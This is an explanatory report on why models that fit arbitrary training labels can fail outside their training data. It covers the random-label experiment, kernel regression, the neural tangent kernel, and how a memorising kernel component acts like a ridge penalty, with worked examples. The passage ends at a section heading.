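# Why models that can fit any labels on their training data fail on inputs outside it

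## Kernels, supports and the random-label experiment

In supervised machine learning, a model is a function with adjustable parameters that maps an input, such as a photograph, to a label, such as "dog". Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the training loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct labels on a finite set of examples. The goal is generalisation, which means correctly labelling inputs that were not among the examples. Large neural networks have enough parameters to reach zero training loss by storing the label of each training example, and a stored label gives no information about any other input. A good fit to the examples may therefore not mean that the network has found a rule connecting inputs to labels, as is usually hoped.

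### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed how easily ordinary networks can fit arbitrary labels in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016, published at a conference in 2017). They copied the training sets of two standard collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images in 10 classes, and ImageNet, with about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes, and replaced every label in the copies with a class drawn at random. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), an updated version of the paper, gives the example of a picture of a dog labelled "airplane". The random labels were fixed, so each image had the same label on every pass through the training data.

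They trained the same networks on these copies as on the true labels, without retuning any settings. The CIFAR-10 networks were small versions of Inception and AlexNet (convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters) and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no built-in structure specific to images. For ImageNet they used the full Inception V3. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with data augmentation and other explicit regularisers switched off.

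| Network and data | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
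| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The networks trained on random labels test at chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that random training labels have no statistical relationship to the test labels, so the expected test accuracy with k classes is at most 1/k.

Both Inception runs on CIFAR-10 reached 100% training accuracy, so that figure alone could not show which network had learned anything about photographs. The most important result for judging a fitted model is that low training error is not by itself evidence of a learned rule. In *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) take the experiment to show that we could deduce "nothing at all" about test performance from training performance.

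According to the retrospective *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, reaching zero loss on random labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as on true ones, so ease of training does not settle whether a model will generalise either. Explicit regularisers, which are meant to discourage fitting random labels, did not reliably prevent it. With both dropout and weight decay, Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels.

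The experiment also exposed a limit of a family of guarantees from classical learning theory. These bound the gap between training error and error on fresh data by the capacity of the model class, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the theory for non-specialists. The two Inception runs share a model class and a training algorithm, but their gaps are about 14 and 90 percentage points. A bound that depends only on the class and the algorithm has to allow for the larger gap, so it is too loose to be useful for the smaller one.

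Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on any n distinct inputs with d coordinates. Their construction projects each input onto a line, which turns it into a single number, and gives each number a hidden unit that switches on just below it. The lowest number activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on. One can then choose the output weights in order, each removing the remaining error on the next example. For CIFAR-10 images as the experiment cropped them (28 by 28 pixels in three colours), this takes about 102,000 weights, far fewer than the 1.2 million in the smallest network in the table.

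Inception's 85.75% accuracy on new photographs could not come from stored labels alone, so these results don't show that a network trained on true labels memorises instead of learning. The runs in which Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the labels are probably more informative. The networks still fitted every training label, right or wrong, and their test error climbed steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the networks capturing the remaining signal and fitting the noise by brute force. If so, one trained model can contain both a rule and a store of exceptions.

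*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained on fully random labels still learn properties of the input images, and that this can help or hurt further training on fresh images. The networks cannot learn a rule for the labels, because random labels follow no rule.

### Kernel regression and the ridge

To say how far a label stored at one input affects the prediction at another, one needs a kernel: a function K(x, x′) that says how far fitting a label at x′ moves the prediction at x. Kernel regression builds a whole prediction rule out of such a function. Let X stand for the n training inputs and y for the list of their labels, written as numbers. The prediction at any input x is

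$$f(x) = K(x, X)\,K(X, X)^{-1}\,y.$$

Here K(X, X) is the n-by-n table of kernel values between pairs of training inputs, and K(x, X) is the row of values between x and each training input. Solving K(X, X)α = y gives one coefficient α_i for each training example, and the prediction at x is the sum of α_i K(x, x_i) over those examples. The formula interpolates the training data, meaning that at each training input it returns that input's label exactly, including any noise.

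With a single training example the formula shrinks to

$$f(x) = \frac{K(x, x_1)}{K(x_1, x_1)}\,y_1.$$

If K(x, x₁) is half of K(x₁, x₁), the prediction at x is half the label. If K(x, x₁) is zero, the prediction at x is zero whatever the label was. A delta-type kernel is positive when the two inputs are the same, or nearly so, and zero or negligible otherwise. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), behaves almost this way when the inputs are far apart relative to its width σ. At a distance of 5σ, its value is about four millionths of its peak.

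Kernels can also be added together. If K is the sum of a delta-type kernel and one that links different inputs, the fitted function splits into two parts with the same coefficients α_i. The memorising component uses the delta-type kernel, and the structured component uses the other, which is why it can extend a rule to new inputs.

Infinitely many functions fit the same training labels exactly. Each kernel defines a norm, which measures the size of a function, and the formula above gives the fitting function with the smallest norm, called the minimum-norm interpolant. The kernel therefore determines how that function extends from the training data to other inputs. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, note that gradient descent, the standard step-by-step training method, converges to the same function if it starts from zero.

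That choice can work well. Zhang and colleagues solved the equation for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and got 1.2% test error with an exact fit and no regularisation. A model can also fit its training data exactly and still predict well when some of the training labels are wrong, which is known as benign overfitting. But Belkin and colleagues found that the Laplacian kernel, which is less smooth than the Gaussian, needed only about twice as many passes to fit random labels as to fit the original ones. Deep networks are therefore not the only models that can fit random labels.

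A small norm does not prove that a model has learned a rule. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the MNIST digits with a wavelet transform, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error halved. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more broadly that accounts of this kind treat low norm as a form of simplicity without a theorem that connects it to generalisation. Proofs exist for special cases such as linear regression, but Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that these depend on explicit conditions on the data.

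A ridge relaxes the demand for an exact fit. Instead of requiring f(x_i) = y_i, one minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ times the squared norm of f, which changes the formula to

$$f(x) = K(x, X)\,\bigl(K(X, X) + \lambda I\bigr)^{-1}\,y.$$

The penalty adds a constant λ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix. With one training example, K(x₁, x₁) = 1 and λ = 0.1, the fitted value at x₁ is about 0.91 times the label. As λ shrinks to zero, the fitted function approaches the minimum-norm interpolant.

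### From kernels to wide networks

A neural network has no kernel written into it, but training gives it one. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, considered what a small gradient step does to the function that the network computes. A step on the example (x′, y′) shifts every parameter a little, and the shift changes the output at every other input too. For squared error and step size η, the output at x changes by approximately η Θ(x, x′)(y′ − f(x′)), where

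$$\Theta(x, x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p}$$

adds up, over all parameters θ_p, how sensitive the two outputs are to the same parameter. This is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. If no parameter matters to both inputs, training on one leaves the other alone.

In an ordinary network, Θ changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that, under a suitable scaling of the weights, Θ converges to a fixed kernel as the layers become infinitely wide and stays constant during training. In their simulations, the kernel of a network 500 units wide had visibly grown after 200 training steps, while at a width of 10,000 it had hardly changed. In the infinite-width limit, training to convergence on squared error gives the kernel regression formula with a vanishing ridge, plus a term left over from the network's random initial output.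 This term is zero on the training inputs. At an input whose kernel value with every training input is zero, only this term remains, so the trained network returns exactly what it returned before training.

It is unclear how far these results apply to networks in use. Lavie and colleagues describe the fixed-kernel case as "lazy" learning, in which internal representations are essentially frozen, and caution that practical networks often operate far from it. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) states more bluntly that a fixed kernel cannot capture feature learning, the reorganisation of internal representations during training. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) place kernel regression among the field's solvable settings, in a role like that of the harmonic oscillator in physics. That seems about right,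 since a kernel calculation is exact for kernel methods and a good approximation for very wide networks under the right scaling. For other networks, it provides hypotheses that experiments have to confirm.

### The training support and three kinds of test

Learning theory assumes that training examples are independent draws from one distribution, usually written D. The training sample is the finite set of examples actually drawn. The training support is the set of all inputs that D can produce, nearly all of which the sample will miss when the inputs are photographs. Sterkenburg and colleagues define the true risk of a model h, the quantity that classical theory tries to control, as

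$$L_D(h) = P_{(X,Y)\sim D}\,[h(X) \neq Y],$$

the probability of an error on a fresh draw from D. Inputs outside the support have probability zero, so they contribute nothing to it. A model can have a true risk of zero and be wrong on every one of them.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on a toy problem, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training data, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A star at the top right is inside the training support even if it is missing from the sample, while a star at the top left is outside it however many training pictures one draws.

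A test can therefore relate to the training data in three ways. An i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test uses fresh draws from the training distribution. A shifted but overlapping test changes the distribution but keeps some inputs that could have appeared in training, as when stars and moons may appear in any corner. A disjoint test uses only inputs that could not have appeared in training, as when stars and moons swap corners. "Out-of-distribution" usually covers both the overlapping and the disjoint case, but the difference matters here because a model can still succeed on the overlapping inputs using whatever worked in training.

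The next table gives the expected accuracy of three idealised models, assuming equal numbers of stars and moons and no test picture that nearly duplicates a training picture. One model uses shape, one uses only location, and one has stored its training labels and guesses on any other picture.

| Test | Shape | Location | Stored labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| I.i.d.: usual corners | 100% | 100% | 50% |
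| Shifted but overlapping: any corner | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Disjoint: corners swapped | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained behaved like the location model. It did very well on new pictures with the usual placement and fell to random guessing once location no longer predicted the label. The 50% for stored labels in the i.i.d. row depends on the no-duplicates assumption. If the support is small enough for the sample to cover most of it, new draws will mostly repeat training inputs and a pure memoriser will pass the i.i.d. test.

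### Two kinds of shortcut channel

The location model and the stored-label model both reach zero training loss without using shape, which is the core feature, meaning the property that predicts the label in both training and deployment. In this report, a "shortcut channel" is any part of a model through which training loss can fall without the model learning the intended rule. The established term, "shortcut learning", is narrower. Geirhos and colleagues reserve "shortcut" for decision rules that pass an i.i.d. test but fail on systematically different data, and they class solutions that already fail the i.i.d. test as overfitting. Under their definitions, the location rule is a shortcut and a store of labels is normally overfitting.

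A memorising component is a shortcut channel that works one example at a time. It supplies the correct label for each training input but adds little or nothing on other inputs. The prediction on a new input therefore depends almost entirely on the rest of the model, and it is a guess if the rest has learned little.

The other kind of channel is a spurious feature, a property that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. When new inputs have the feature, the model applies a false rule to them. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. A rule about tokens can still produce a diagnosis for a scan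 from an unfamiliar hospital, where stored labels would have had no effect.

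## Calculating what a memorising component learns and what it leaves unlearned

Memorising a training label removes an error that the rest of the model would have learned from. A memorising component can therefore leave a rule partly or almost entirely unlearned, even when the rest of the model could express it perfectly. With a fixed kernel, we can calculate how much of the rule is left unlearned. On every input outside the training sample, the model makes the same predictions as its structured component would if trained alone with a ridge penalty.

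### Splitting the fit into two parts

Let the model be f = g + h, where the structured component g has kernel K_s and the memorising component h has the purest delta-type kernel, a single spike of height ρ > 0. The kernel of f is then

$$K(x, x') = K_s(x, x') + \rho\,\delta(x, x'),$$

where δ(x, x′) is 1 for identical inputs and 0 for different ones. If no training input occurs twice, δ affects only the diagonal of the kernel matrix, which becomes K_s(X, X) + ρI.

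The matrix K_s(X, X) may not be invertible, in which case g alone cannot fit every set of labels. But a kernel matrix never has a negative eigenvalue, and adding ρI raises every eigenvalue by ρ. The sum is therefore always invertible, and the coefficients

$$\alpha = \bigl(K_s(X, X) + \rho I\bigr)^{-1} y$$

exist for any labels y, including random ones. This is true however small ρ is. Both parts use these coefficients:

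$$g(x) = K_s(x, X)\,\alpha, \qquad h(x) = \begin{cases} \rho\,\alpha_i & \text{if } x = x_i, \\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is not a training input.} \end{cases}$$

At a training input, f returns the label exactly, so h(x_i) = y_i − g(x_i). In other words, h supplies whatever g gets wrong. At any other input h is zero, which leaves

$$f(x) = g(x) = K_s(x, X)\,\bigl(K_s(X, X) + \rho I\bigr)^{-1} y.$$

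This is the ridge regression formula, with kernel K_s and ridge ρ. The model has zero training error, but on every input outside the training sample it makes the same predictions as a ridge regression with noticeable training errors. This is true whether or not the input lies in the support of the training distribution.

The minimum-norm property explains why the labels divide in this way. Of all the pairs g and h that add up to the right labels, kernel regression selects the pair with the smallest ‖g‖² + ‖h‖², where each norm belongs to that part's own kernel. For h, the squared norm is the sum of h(x_i)²/ρ over the training inputs, so a larger ρ makes stored labels cheaper. Replacing h(x_i) by y_i − g(x_i) turns the total into

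$$\|g\|^2 + \frac{1}{\rho}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - g(x_i)\bigr)^2,$$

and multiplying by ρ gives the ridge objective. The monograph *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) proves the result as a theorem: the minimum-norm interpolant under the combined kernel is the ridge fit plus a spike at each training input, and the height of the spike is the ridge fit's error there.

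Texts scale the ridge differently. The monograph averages the squared errors over the n examples, so a spike of height ρ corresponds to a ridge of ρ/n. *Make the most of what you have* (2025), a work on matrix computations, sums the errors, as here, so the ridge is ρ.

The survey *Deep learning* (2021) points out that adding small spikes equal to a predictor's errors at the training inputs turns any predictor into an interpolating one. Spikes added after training would leave g as it was. A memorising component h that trains alongside g changes what g learns, because any part of a label that h supplies is no longer an error for g to correct. The stored values also don't estimate anything. *A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property of the minimum $l_2$-norm* (2022) makes a similar split in linear regression and describes the overfitting part as "not expected to be a good estimator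 of anything".

### The share of each label pattern

How much g learns depends on how well the labels suit its kernel. An eigenvector v of K_s(X, X) is a list of n numbers that the matrix only rescales, so K_s(X, X)v = λv. From here on, λ stands for this eigenvalue and ρ for the ridge. The eigenvector can be read as a pattern of labels across the training set. There are n such patterns, all perpendicular to each other, and any set of labels y is a weighted sum of them. If v has length one, its weight in the labels is c = v · y.

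In the direction of v, the inverse matrix simply divides by λ + ρ, so α has the component c/(λ + ρ). Multiplying by λ gives the part that g fits on the training inputs, and multiplying by ρ gives the part that h fits:

$$v \cdot g(X) = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \rho}\,c, \qquad v \cdot h(X) = \frac{\rho}{\lambda + \rho}\,c.$$

The two shares always add up to the whole label, so training error is zero for every positive ρ. If λ is 100 times ρ, g learns 99% of the pattern. If λ equals ρ, it learns half, and if λ is a hundredth of ρ, it learns 1%.

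The same shares apply to new inputs. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, write the output of a fully trained wide network as a sum with one term for each eigenvector. If K_s were the only kernel, the term for v would be c K_s(x, X)v/λ at an input x. With the memorising component, it is c K_s(x, X)v/(λ + ρ), which is λ/(λ + ρ) times as large. If g has learned half of a pattern on the training set, it also contributes half of the full amount at every new input.

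A pattern has a large eigenvalue when many training inputs support it. Suppose m inputs share a property, and K_s equals 1 between any two of them and 0 between them and all the others. The pattern that gives these m inputs the same label has eigenvalue m. With ρ = 10, g learns 9% of this pattern from one example, 50% from ten and 99% from 990. A memorising component therefore interferes most with learning rules that few examples support. Patterns that give different labels to members of the group have eigenvalue zero because K_s treats the members as identical, so only h can fit these patterns.

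The share formula also explains how one model can learn a rule from true labels and memorise random ones. If the labels are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, the average of c² is 1 for every eigenvector, so the labels are spread evenly over all n patterns. If only r of the eigenvalues are large enough to matter next to ρ, h then stores roughly a fraction 1 − r/n of these labels, measured by squared length, and often more. Labels that follow a rule suited to K_s are concentrated in the patterns with large eigenvalues, where g learns nearly everything.

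In classification only the sign of the output may matter, and then a small share can be enough. When ρ is much larger than every eigenvalue, the prediction at a new input is approximately

$$g(x) \approx \frac{1}{\rho}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_s(x, x_i)\,y_i,$$

a vote of the training labels weighted by similarity and then scaled down. The vote may well have the right sign. But almost anything else that contributes to the output can outweigh it, such as the random initial output that a network retains on inputs unrelated to its training data. The balance between patterns changes too, since a pattern with a small eigenvalue loses a larger fraction of its contribution than one with a large eigenvalue. Accuracy can therefore hold up well after g has lost most of the rule, or it can collapse, and the share alone does not determine which.

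### A worked example with two training points

Take K_s(x, x′) = xx′, for which g is always a straight line through the origin, and let the training inputs be 1 and 2. Ridge regression then chooses the slope w that minimises Σ(y − wx)² + ρw². Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2 + \rho}.$$

Let the labels follow the rule y = x, so that they are 1 and 2, and let ρ = 1. The kernel matrix is

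$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Solving 2α₁ + 2α₂ = 1 and 2α₁ + 5α₂ = 2 gives α₁ = 1/6 and α₂ = 1/3. The slope of g is α₁ · 1 + α₂ · 2 = 5/6, which agrees with the formula above. At input 1, g gives 5/6 and h adds the missing 1/6. At input 2, g gives 5/3 and h adds the missing 1/3. At input 3, h is zero, so the model predicts 2.5 instead of 3.

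The share formula gives the same answer with less work. The labels are proportional to the pattern (1, 2), whose eigenvalue is 1² + 2² = 5, so g learns 5/(5 + 1) of the rule. With ρ = 100, g learns 5/(5 + 100), or about 5%, and the prediction at 3 drops to 0.14.

| Labels at 1 and 2 | ρ | g at 1 and 2 | h at 1 and 2 | Training error | Prediction at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.01 | 0.998, 1.996 | 0.002, 0.004 | 0 | 2.99 |
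| 1, 2 | 1 | 0.833, 1.667 | 0.167, 0.333 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 1, 2 | 100 | 0.048, 0.095 | 0.952, 1.905 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 1, −1 | 1 | −0.167, −0.333 | 1.167, −0.667 | 0 | −0.50 |

The first three models have identical outputs on the training inputs, but an input very close to a training point can reveal the memorising component. When ρ = 1, the model outputs 1 at the input 1 but 0.834 at 1.001.

In the last row, the labels 1 and −1 do not lie on any line through the origin. Nine tenths of their squared length falls on the pattern (2, −1), which has eigenvalue zero, so h has to store all of it. The remaining tenth falls on (1, 2), and g learns 5/6 of that part, so the model predicts −0.5 at the input 3 instead of zero. A model that has mostly memorised its labels can still give definite predictions on other inputs, and those predictions may reflect little more than accidents in the labels.

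More data would help in the third row. If ρ stays at 100 but the training inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, the eigenvalue of the rule rises from 5 to 385. The share of g rises to 79%, and the prediction at 11 is 8.7.

### Why longer training does not change the shares

One might hope that g would catch up if training went on for longer. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, shows that it does not. Let r_t = y − f_t(X) be the residual at time t, meaning the errors that remain on the training inputs. For squared loss (with the conventional factor of one half) and a model that starts from zero output, the two parts change as

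$$\frac{d}{dt}\,g_t(X) = K_s(X, X)\,r_t, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\,h_t(X) = \rho\,r_t.$$

Along an eigenvector v, g therefore grows at λ times the residual and h at ρ times the same residual. Together they shrink the residual at the rate λ + ρ, so it equals c e^{−(λ+ρ)t}, and the fitted parts are

$$v \cdot g_t(X) = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\rho}\,c\,\bigl(1 - e^{-(\lambda+\rho)t}\bigr), \qquad v \cdot h_t(X) = \frac{\rho}{\lambda+\rho}\,c\,\bigl(1 - e^{-(\lambda+\rho)t}\bigr).$$

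The ratio of g to h is λ to ρ at all times. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, derive learning curves with this structure for a kernel with a linear part and a diagonal part. In their formulas without a ridge, the model has fitted a fraction 1 − r of a pattern on the training inputs, where r is the fraction still left. The corresponding factor for new inputs is (1 − r)s/(s + b), where s and b are rescaled versions of λ and ρ, and only 1 − r depends on time.

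The initial speed of g is λc, with or without the memorising component h. But h ends training sooner, because g stops changing once the residual is gone. In the two-point example with ρ = 100, the residual falls by 99% by time 0.044, when g has learned less than 5% of the rule. Without h, the same reduction would take until time 0.92, and g would then have learned 99% of the rule. Fast convergence can therefore result from memorisation.

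A structured component trained alone would reach the share λ/(λ + ρ) at time ln(1 + λ/ρ)/λ, which is close to 1/ρ when λ is much smaller than ρ. For patterns with small eigenvalues, full training with a memorising component therefore leaves g about where early stopping at time 1/ρ would, but early stopping, unlike full training, leaves a visible training error.

The share is constant for each pattern but not for the labels as a whole. Patterns with large eigenvalues decay fastest, and g has its largest share in them. Most of the improvement early in training therefore comes from g, and h contributes more later. This agrees with what Boncoraglio and Zdeborová call the usual picture of training on noisy labels, in which a model first learns structure the examples share and only later fits labels it cannot predict.

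### The same result as Bayesian inference

The formula for f also follows from probability theory. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Its kernel gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. Suppose that, before seeing any data, g and h are independent Gaussian processes with mean zero and kernels K_s and ρδ. The values of h at different inputs are then independent, each with variance ρ.

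Consider h alone, and suppose that one learns its exact values at all n training inputs. These values carry no information about h at an unseen input, because they are independent of it. The posterior there, which is the distribution after taking the data into account, is the same as the prior: mean zero and variance ρ. A million further examples would not change this. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* proves the corresponding result for the sum of g and h. At an unseen input, the posterior mean of the sum equals that of g, and the posterior variance is that of g plus the full prior variance of h:

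$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x) \mid y] = K_s(x, x) - K_s(x, X)\bigl(K_s(X, X) + \rho I\bigr)^{-1}K_s(X, x) + \rho.$$

The posterior mean of g is the ridge formula again. It is also the posterior mean in ordinary regression with noisy labels, where each label is g(x_i) plus an independent error of variance ρ. The structured component therefore learns from clean labels as cautiously as it would if they had noise of variance ρ. If ρ is large, noise could explain even labels that follow a simple rule.

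In the two-point example, the prior for g is a line whose slope has mean zero and variance one. With ρ = 1, the two labels move the slope's mean to 0.83 and reduce its variance to 0.17. With ρ = 100, the mean is 0.05 and the variance is 0.95, so the data have barely changed the prior. A Gaussian process would give this uncertainty along with its prediction of 0.14 at input 3. A network trained by gradient descent outputs one number, which doesn't show that the network learned almost nothing about the slope.

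### What the calculation depends on

The derivation assumes a fixed kernel, squared loss and a model whose output is the sum of two parts. It also assumes that no input occurs twice, since a memorising component gives repeated inputs the same value. The formulas are only approximate for a kernel with a narrow spike of finite width.

The fixed kernel is probably the most restrictive assumption for neural networks. If the kernel changes during training, λ and ρ have no single value for the share formula, and one has to measure how much a network has memorised. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) claims that a related split holds even when the kernel changes a lot. It divides the outputs on the training set into a "signal channel", where training can change them, and a "reservoir", which does not affect predictions on any test set. This split is between directions in the space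 of training outputs, not between two additive parts of the model, so it does not give the shares for networks whose kernels change.

Under a loss other than squared loss, the gradient of that loss replaces the residual in the equations for g and h. It still drives both parts, so the ratio of λ to ρ along each eigenvector remains. However, a memorising component is no longer generally equivalent to a ridge.

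If we add an explicit ridge κ to a model that already has a memorising component, the coefficients under squared loss become (K_s(X, X) + (ρ + κ)I)⁻¹y. Predictions on new inputs then depend only on the sum ρ + κ, while the training error also depends on how much of the sum is ridge. Calculations in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) agree with this. In the paper's model, 90% of the labels follow a linear rule and 10% are random. The paper compares a linear classifier, which has no memorising part, with two kernels that each behave in high dimensions like a linear part plus a diagonal one.

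| Lowest error on new inputs after tuning the ridge | Squared loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 20.84% | 20.94% |
| Kernel for the erf activation | 20.84% | 20.68% |
| Kernel for the ReLU activation | 20.84% | 20.31% |

Under squared loss, all three reach the same error, as expected if the diagonal part only adds to the ridge. Under hinge loss, which stops penalising an example once the model classifies it correctly by a sufficient margin, the errors differ, but only slightly, so the ridge still predicts them fairly well.

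The ridge interpretation fails completely in some settings. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models trained in the lazy high-dimensional* (2026) analyses diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise from it. In the setting it studies, the nonlinear part of the kernel behaves like a separate offset for each training sample rather than an additive ridge.

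Even where every assumption holds, g learns nearly all of the rule despite the memorising component if λ is much larger than ρ for the rule's patterns. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) proved a result of this kind in *Mind the spikes* for a smooth kernel plus a narrow spike. If the spike shrinks in height and width at suitable rates as the sample grows, the error on fresh inputs from the training distribution approaches the lowest possible value, even though the model fits every noisy label.

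When some labels are wrong, a memorising component can improve g, because a ridge of the right size limits how much of the noise g fits. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová calculated this effect for data in which some labels follow a linear rule and the rest are random. If the diagonal part of the kernel is too small relative to the linear part, the error on new inputs falls and then rises, so stopping training early gives a lower error. If the diagonal part is too large, the error falls until the fit is exact, but g learns less of the rule than it would with a better-balanced kernel. At the boundary between the two cases, fitting every label exactly gives the lowest error that any kernel in the family reaches at any stopping time.

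## Which kernels and wide networks contain a memorising component

So far the memorising component has been an explicit term in the kernel. Most kernels have no such term, so one has to look for its effect in the kernel matrix K(X, X) of the training inputs. For a smooth kernel on closely spaced inputs, the smallest eigenvalues of this matrix are almost zero. Adding a spike of height ρ to the kernel keeps them at or above ρ.

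The part of the kernel that produces the floor is a memorising component only if it is also close to zero between a training input and a new one. Whether it is depends on the distribution of the inputs as well as the kernel's formula. The same kernel can have almost no memorising component on inputs from a circle and a large one on inputs with thousands of independent coordinates.

### A spike added on purpose

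Haas and colleagues built a memorising component into a kernel to make overfitting harmless. Their spiky-smooth kernel is

$$K(x, x') = K_s(x, x') + \rho\,q\!\left(\frac{x - x'}{\gamma}\right),$$

where K_s is a universal kernel, meaning one that can approximate any continuous function, and the second term is a kernel with a very small width γ. One choice for it is the Laplacian kernel, ρ exp(−‖x − x′‖/γ). As γ shrinks, this term approaches the pure spike ρδ(x, x′) of the earlier calculation.

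Their theorem about this kernel's error on fresh inputs sets conditions on the inputs, the height and the width. The inputs must be spread out, so that the probability of an input falling in any given tiny ball is also tiny. The height ρ must tend to zero as the number n of examples grows, since a large ridge would stop the structured component from learning the whole rule. But ρ must shrink slowly enough that nρ⁴ grows without limit, because a ridge that vanishes too fast can let the structured component fit noise.

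The width has to be small enough to keep the spikes apart. There are about n²/2 pairs of training inputs, and in d dimensions the chance that a given pair lies within a distance r is of order r^d. The closest pair is therefore about n^(−2/d) apart, and the theorem requires a width slightly below this. For 10,000 inputs, ignoring constants, this distance is 0.0001 in two dimensions and 0.16 in ten, so the condition is much milder in higher dimensions.

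With a suitable ρ, the error also falls as fast as any method can achieve for target functions of a given smoothness, apart from a logarithmic factor. Optimally regularised models that don't interpolate reach the same rate. Haas and colleagues conclude that, with the right kernel, overfitting is "neither intrinsically helpful nor harmful".

Ordinary kernels do much worse in a fixed dimension. Haas and colleagues proved this for a class that includes the neural tangent kernels of fully connected ReLU networks. (A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.) Suppose a function's training error on noisy labels is lower than the true rule's by a fixed fraction of the noise variance, and its norm is at most a constant times that of the minimum-norm interpolant. Its error on new inputs then exceeds the lowest possible error by at least a constant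 times the noise variance, however much data there is. Gradient descent satisfies the norm condition whenever it is stopped and with any ridge penalty, so avoiding this excess error requires fitting the noise less closely or changing the kernel.

A narrow spike can fit a wrong label and cause less error on other inputs than a smooth function would, because it is wrong on a smaller volume. With n training inputs in d dimensions, each has a region of volume about 1/n to itself. A smooth function that fits a wrong label is also wrong on a fixed fraction of that region, and n such regions add up to a constant share of the input space. A spike of width n^(−2/d) is wrong on a volume of only about 1/n², which adds up to about 1/n over all the training inputs. Making an ordinary kernel narrower is not enough, because the fitted function then drops to zero between the training inputs and loses the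 underlying rule along with the noise.

### A network that separates into signal and spikes

One can also put the spike into a wide network by changing its activation function, the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies. Haas and colleagues worked out which activation functions produce a narrow Gaussian spike in the neural tangent kernel. With one choice of signs in the formula, the answer is close to a fast sine wave with a small amplitude:

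$$\omega(z) = \sqrt{\gamma}\,\sin\!\left(\sqrt{2/\gamma}\;z + \pi/4\right).$$

The test used 15 points drawn at random from a circle. Each point's label was its first coordinate plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.25. Two networks learned from these points by gradient descent, under the scaling that keeps the kernel nearly fixed. Both networks had two layers, 20,000 hidden units and an initial output of exactly zero. One used plain ReLUs. The other used ReLU(z) + ω(z) with γ = 1/5000, which makes the added term about 0.014 sin(100z + π/4).

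The plain ReLU network overfitted harmfully, and its test error rose during training. The modified network quickly fitted every noisy label and still came close to the lowest possible test error. Haas and colleagues could then take it apart, because the activation is a sum and the output layer is linear:

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x) + \sum_j a_j\,\omega(w_j \cdot x).$$

The first sum, the structured component, is the output of an ordinary ReLU network with the trained weights, and it gave a smooth curve without the spikes. In the second sum, the sine waves of the hidden units add up to the noise in the labels at the training points and nearly cancel between them. This is direct evidence that gradient descent on a real network divides the labels between the two components as the kernel calculation predicts. However, the network was very wide and the problem was tiny, and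 the other amplitudes and frequencies that Haas and colleagues tried worked less well. They say it is unclear how to design such activations for more complex architectures.

### Why high-dimensional kernels have a spike anyway

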